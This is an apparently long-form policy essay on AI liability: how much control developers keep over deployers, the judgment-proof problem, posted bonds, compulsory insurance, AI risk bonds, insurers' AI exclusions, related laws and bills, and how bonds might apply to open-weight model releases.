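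Developers pass much of the risk to deployers but keep considerable power over how deployers use their models. Anthropic monitors use and can warn a customer, slow its access or cut it off. It also blocks some answers automatically, and customers in fields such as cybersecurity must apply to have those safeguards adjusted. OpenAI's 2025 agreement prohibited customers from bypassing its safety measures.

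The right to cut off access is probably the strongest of these powers. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer or one of its users has broken the rules, and it owes the customer no compensation for any business lost as a result. OpenAI could suspend access without notice where necessary to stop a credible risk of harm. A firm with only one supplier could lose its whole product overnight, as FoloToy nearly did. The threat is less believable for very large customers, because the developer would not want to lose their fees.

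Developers' rights to investigate are weaker. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the model. That falls well short of a right to inspect customers yearly or test the finished assistant before launch. The audit clause in OpenAI's 2025 agreement instead let customers ask once a year for independent auditors' reports on OpenAI's security, but those reports did not cover whether its models gave safe answers.

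A developer can't cut off a customer for breaking rules if it never finds out, and most of the developers that PIRG tested asked new customers almost nothing about their plans. Still, a developer that can cut off its customers has far more power over them than IBM has over someone who has downloaded Granite.

A developer with this much control could prevent many failures, so it matters whether those failures can damage its reputation. Anthropic requires customer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but the disclosure "does not need to identify Anthropic, Claude, or the model used". Anthropic may publicly name its business customers unless they opt out, which could help a reporter trace a failure but won't tell a patient much. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was more restrictive. It barred OpenAI and its customers from using each other's names in marketing or making public statements about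 their relationship without written permission. Trademark law would normally let a clinic say truthfully whose model it used, but a clinic that signed this agreement gave up some of that freedom.

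## Posted bonds and insurance where a name is not enough

A company whose model causes a disaster may lose customers and owe damages, but it cannot lose more than it is worth. A developer worth $10 billion therefore has no more financial reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster than a $10 billion one.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the risk as a risk of owing $30,000.

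Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could spend $20 million on a safety measure that cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Society would save

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million,

but the developer would save only

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million.

The developer declines the measure, although it is worth two and a half times its cost. Perfect attribution and a court that always awarded full damages would not change this, because the measure would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $20 billion to lose.

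Besides taking too little care, such a company may take on too much risky business. In another of Shavell's examples, a power company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would pay for so little of that damage. A developer might release a model for the same reason.

The problem is smaller if the developer is liable only when it was careless. Suppose the measure cuts the chance of the disaster from 0.5% to 0.4%. If the developer must pay either way, the measure reduces its expected loss from $50 million to $40 million, which doesn't justify spending $20 million. If using the measure removes its liability, the developer saves the whole $50 million, so the $20 million is worth spending. But the court has to know that a careful developer would have used the measure, and courts tend to judge care by what the rest of the industry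 does.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered which AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most that any company can insure commercially. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not have, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have depended on investors putting in more money after a disaster.

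### Three ways to put up the money

A government could make developers commit money before anything goes wrong. A developer can post a bond by handing over cash or buying a guarantee from a surety company, which pays if the developer causes a specified harm or breaks a specified promise. The surety can then reclaim the money from the developer. With compulsory liability insurance, an insurer pays the victims and usually cannot reclaim the money, so it charges a premium for the risk. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose a third arrangement, based on the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes.

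| | Posted or surety bond | Compulsory liability insurance | AI risk bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who puts up the money | The developer, or a surety that can reclaim it from the developer | An insurer | Investors, who place it in escrow |
| What triggers payment | A harm or broken promise specified in advance | A legal claim that the policy covers | A bad outcome that the developer defines before the sale |
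| Who receives it | The regulator or the victims | The victims | The victims |
| Whether the price responds to conduct | A surety's fee can; with cash, the developer simply loses the money | Yes, if the insurer can see how careful the developer is | Yes, when the developer sells a new bond |

A cash bond does not solve the judgment-proof problem on its own. If a developer worth $10 billion sets aside $2 billion, it can still lose only $10 billion. But the bond keeps the $2 billion available for victims, because the developer can't pay it out to shareholders first. A surety adds outside money, but it will want collateral from a developer that might be unable to repay it.

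Bonds can do more when they penalise misconduct instead of harm. In the example, adopting the measure would cost the developer $10 million more than it would gain. If a regulator could check whether the developer had adopted it, a bond of slightly more than $10 million would be enough. If the regulator caught only half of all violations, the bond would have to exceed $20 million. Both amounts are far less than the $20 billion the developer would need to have at risk if it paid only after a disaster. However, the regulator has to know which measures are worth requiring, and that is often the hard part.

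Insurance can restore the full incentive even if the regulator doesn't know this, as long as the insurer does. Suppose the developer had to insure against the whole $50 billion, at a premium equal to the expected damage.

| | What the $20 million measure saves the developer | Does it adopt the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million | No |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can see the measure | $50 million | Yes |
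| Full insurance, and the insurer cannot see it | $0 | No |

The situation in the last row is worse than having no insurance, because the developer has passed the whole loss to the insurer and doesn't get a lower premium for taking care. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance improves care only where insurers can observe it. Compulsory insurance still does some good where they can't, because a company that must pay for the expected damage will stay out of businesses that aren't worth the risk.

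Few developers would buy this much cover voluntarily. For Shavell's $100,000 policy, 70% of the premium would cover harm that the policyholder could not have paid for anyway.

### What happened to mine bonds

Under a federal law of 1977, an American coal company must post a bond before it receives a mining permit. The bond must be large enough for the regulator to restore the land if the company doesn't. The regulator returns the money in stages as the restoration progresses. It keeps some for at least five years after the last planting, or ten in dry regions, in case the new vegetation dies.

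The system's worst failure came from accepting promises instead of money. The law let companies that passed tests of financial strength "self-bond", or guarantee their own debts. In 2015 and 2016 Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy filed for bankruptcy with more than $2 billion of self-bonds between them. Arch and Peabody replaced theirs with outside guarantees when they left bankruptcy, so the public avoided the worst outcome. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, suggested that Congress abolish self-bonding.

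Bonds can also be far too small. The minimum federal bond for an oil and gas lease stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, when the government raised it to $150,000.

Posted bonds suit AI best where a company has promised something definite. For example, a host might promise to keep certain safety filters switched on. A coal regulator can use the mining plan to estimate the cost of restoring a site, and can later check whether grass is growing, but nobody can estimate the cost of a model's worst failure that way or say when the danger has passed.

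### Whether AI risk bonds weaken the incentive

In Papyshev and colleagues' model, investors choose between a safe asset and a developer's bond. They lose all their money if the model's impact falls below an agreed threshold. If investors did not mind risk, the bond's return *R* would have to satisfy

(1 − *q*) × *R* = *r*,

where *q* is the chance of losing everything and *r* is the safe return, both returns including repayment of the original sum. With safe interest of 4%, *r* is 1.04. The bond must then pay about 6.1% if *q* is 2%, and 5.1% if *q* is 1%. On a $500 million bond, a developer that halved its risk would save about $5.4 million a year. The investors in the model do dislike risk, so they demand more than this.

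Papyshev and colleagues prove that the price falls when investors expect better results from the model, and when they are more certain about the results, provided they expect an outcome above the threshold. A developer can therefore save money by disclosing more about a model as well as by making it safer.

But the investors' money also relieves the developer of the cost of harm. If a failure causes $500 million of harm and the bond covers all of it, the developer loses some customers but probably owes the victims nothing more. Papyshev and colleagues answer that a careless developer has to pay investors more and that the loss of the principal encourages care. They are right about the price, but the principal belongs to the investors, so they bear its loss. Catastrophe bonds also typically last three to five years, so a developer that cut its safety work after the sale might not pay a higher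 price until it needed a new bond.

In the largest disasters, a bond barely changes what the developer has to lose. Harm of $50 billion would bankrupt a developer worth $10 billion with or without a $500 million bond, though the bond would give victims more money. For smaller harms, a bond can relieve the developer of some of the loss, but the developer could keep its incentive to prevent them by paying the first part of any claim itself.

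The choice of trigger is a more awkward problem. Developers would define their own, and Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand a higher return if the definition is too narrow. In their model, however, a narrower trigger lowers the return investors demand, because they are less likely to lose their money. Auditors might mark down a narrow trigger, but investors would have little reason to care, so somebody who represents the victims would need to approve the definition.

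AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a similar bond whose price could change during its term. The developer's payments would include a surcharge tied to an independent index of its safety practices, so cutting safety work would cost it money before the bond expired. No such index exists yet, although several organisations already test models for dangerous abilities.

The proposal also estimates how much such bonds could raise. If investors expected to lose 2% a year and wanted another four to six times that to compensate for uncertainty, developers would pay 10–14% of the sum insured. Five large developers paying $10 million each could support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most 1% of the losses from a $50 billion disaster, though according to AI Frontiers the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

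### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Ordinary business policies have covered many AI accidents by default, because insurers wrote them without AI in mind. Insurers are now removing some of that cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions that year. By April, state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general liability policies in January. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed broader wording that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of an accusation alone.

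Insurers do not necessarily use the AI exclusions they have had approved. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply the one it obtained. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their policies. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

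Some insurers, by contrast, now cover harms caused by AI. Armilla sells cover of up to $25 million per customer for harms such as invented answers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. AIUC requires certification against a safety standard, with outside tests every quarter, so it can observe at least some of the care its customers take. An AXA XL policy extension covers companies that develop or run their own generative models but not those that use another company's service, which excludes most deployers.

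OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover by October 2025. A fair premium for that amount would give the $10 billion developer little reason to adopt the $20 million measure, because cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would reduce the premium by only $300,000. Insurers are more likely to influence a developer of that size by refusing to cover it unless it adopts the measure. If the law required cover, a refusal would put the developer's whole business at stake.

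Insurers have trouble setting a price because AI losses vary widely. CSIS contrasts the C$812 that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A single fault in a popular model could also hurt thousands of insured companies at once, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. Trout expects insurers to charge 6–10% of the sum insured for catastrophe cover of a few hundred million dollars, and to stop offering it somewhere beyond $500 million. Professional cover for technology companies typically costs 0.3–3%.

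OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent. A captive that keeps all the risk has the same weakness as a coal company's self-bond, because the money comes from the company whose failure it is meant to cover. Trout would require at least $2 billion of cover from the few most advanced developers, limit it to specified catastrophes, and ban pure captives. The developers could form a mutual, an insurer they own together, and lend it engineers who understand the technology. Because they would share the losses, each would have a reason to watch the others.

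Insurers have a mixed record as safety inspectors. American Nuclear Insurers' engineers inspect power plants, and their ratings affect each plant's premium. In cyber insurance, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and did little to improve their customers' security. Trout, who has a commercial interest in the answer, replies that insurers can still require basic precautions as a condition of cover and charge larger operations more. A developers' mutual seems closer to the nuclear case, because it would have few enough customers to study each one.

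### Laws and bills

Some companies that build AI already have to show that they can pay for harm they cause. A 2012 California law requires anyone testing self-driving cars on public roads to have insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance for $5 million. That amount is reasonable for a single crash but too small for a fault that affects thousands of cars.

General-purpose models have no well-established system of bonds or insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the Commission left it out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022 and later withdrew. The 2026 laws in Illinois and New York that CSIS describes require developers to get outside audits, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would make the largest developers hire licensed inspectors. CSIS also proposes licensed inspectors, an idea that its sponsor,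 the non-profit Fathom, developed.

Other proposals would change what developers owe without ensuring they can pay. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to cause disputes over who pays. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

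The nuclear industry offers a fuller example. Under a 1957 American law, each plant operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute to a second layer after a serious accident, and the government backs both layers. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require similar insurance for AI companies. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) also proposes making developers the only companies liable for AI catastrophes, up to a limit and whether or not they were careless. CSIS objects that about a hundred American reactors stand on known sites, whereas a popular model may run inside millions of business processes. If the model's weights are open, nobody has a list of the places where it runs.

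### Who would post the bond for open weights

Suppose IBM publishes a new Granite model, a host serves it, and a small firm fine-tunes it to make an assistant called CareNotes. The simplest rule would make each company post a bond or buy insurance for what it controls: IBM for faults in the original weights, the host for its settings and filters, and the firm for its fine-tuning. After an accident, investigators could compare CareNotes with the original Granite model to decide whose bond or insurance should pay.

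The host and the firm could renew their cover each year and stop when they closed their services, with some extra time for late claims. IBM can't recall the weights, so its cover has no natural end. If it lasted five years, copies still running in the sixth would be uncovered. If it never ended, IBM would have to keep covering a growing number of models it no longer sold or supported. A fixed term could deal with most ordinary faults, since people tend to move on to newer models, but an attacker could use an old model after its cover ended.

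The simple rule also fails if a stranger removes Granite's safeguards and causes a disaster. The stranger will not have posted a bond. If IBM's cover excludes changes made by other people, the victims get nothing from it, and if it includes those changes, IBM pays for something it did not do. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would attach responsibility to open-weight releases. It would also let victims of a catastrophe claim the full amount from any one of the frontier developers that had worked on a model.

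There is a good argument for making IBM cover modifications it could have foreseen, because before publishing a model it can test how easily someone could remove the safeguards, and it can delay the release if necessary. An insurer could run the same test before quoting a price. The published weights will not change, so in this respect they are easier to insure than a model behind an API. The premium would mostly affect which models IBM released, since IBM can do little about a copy once it is public.

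An AI risk bond could pay out even if nobody identified who caused the harm. One trigger discussed in AI Frontiers would release money once AI-related losses across the industry passed a set level. Victims would not have to prove whose model had hurt them, but a careless developer would share the cost with its competitors.

A law could also require large hosts to carry insurance for every model they serve. Hosts would then have a reason to ask for test results from the maker of a derivative model before offering it. Shavell recommends extending liability in this way where another party has money and can influence the party causing the risk. The requirement would not affect people who run models on their own machines.

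### Whether free releases would survive

The main objection to such rules is that they would end free releases. A developer that gives its weights away can't pass the premium on to buyers, and a student who uploads a derivative couldn't post a serious bond at all. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million in assets would exclude people who would willingly pay the $100,000. Shavell warns that insurance requirements can also shut out people with few assets.

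One reply to this objection is to exempt nearly everyone. Trout's requirement would apply only to the few frontier developers, and the inspection rules in the draft before Congress start at $500 million in annual revenue. Either limit would exempt the student and the firm behind CareNotes. The strong objection to requiring a bond for every upload is therefore much weaker against requiring insurance only for the most capable models.

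Insurance is also much cheaper than holding the full sum in reserve. If a release had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, the expected damage would be $100,000 a year. Even at five to seven times the expected damage, which is AI Frontiers' estimate for catastrophe bonds, cover would cost $500,000 to $700,000 a year. A large developer could afford this, but a university laboratory might not be able to.

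Requiring a developer to pay for a model's expected harm is reasonable when the product has paying customers, but it can block worthwhile free models, because most of their benefit goes to people who pay nothing. Suppose a release is worth $5 million a year to its users and $300,000 to its developer. A $600,000 insurance premium would stop the release, although the public would be better off with the model. If the government offered a fixed grant of $400,000 for releases of this kind, the developer would go ahead. Because the grant would not shrink if the premium fell, the developer would still gain from making the model safer.
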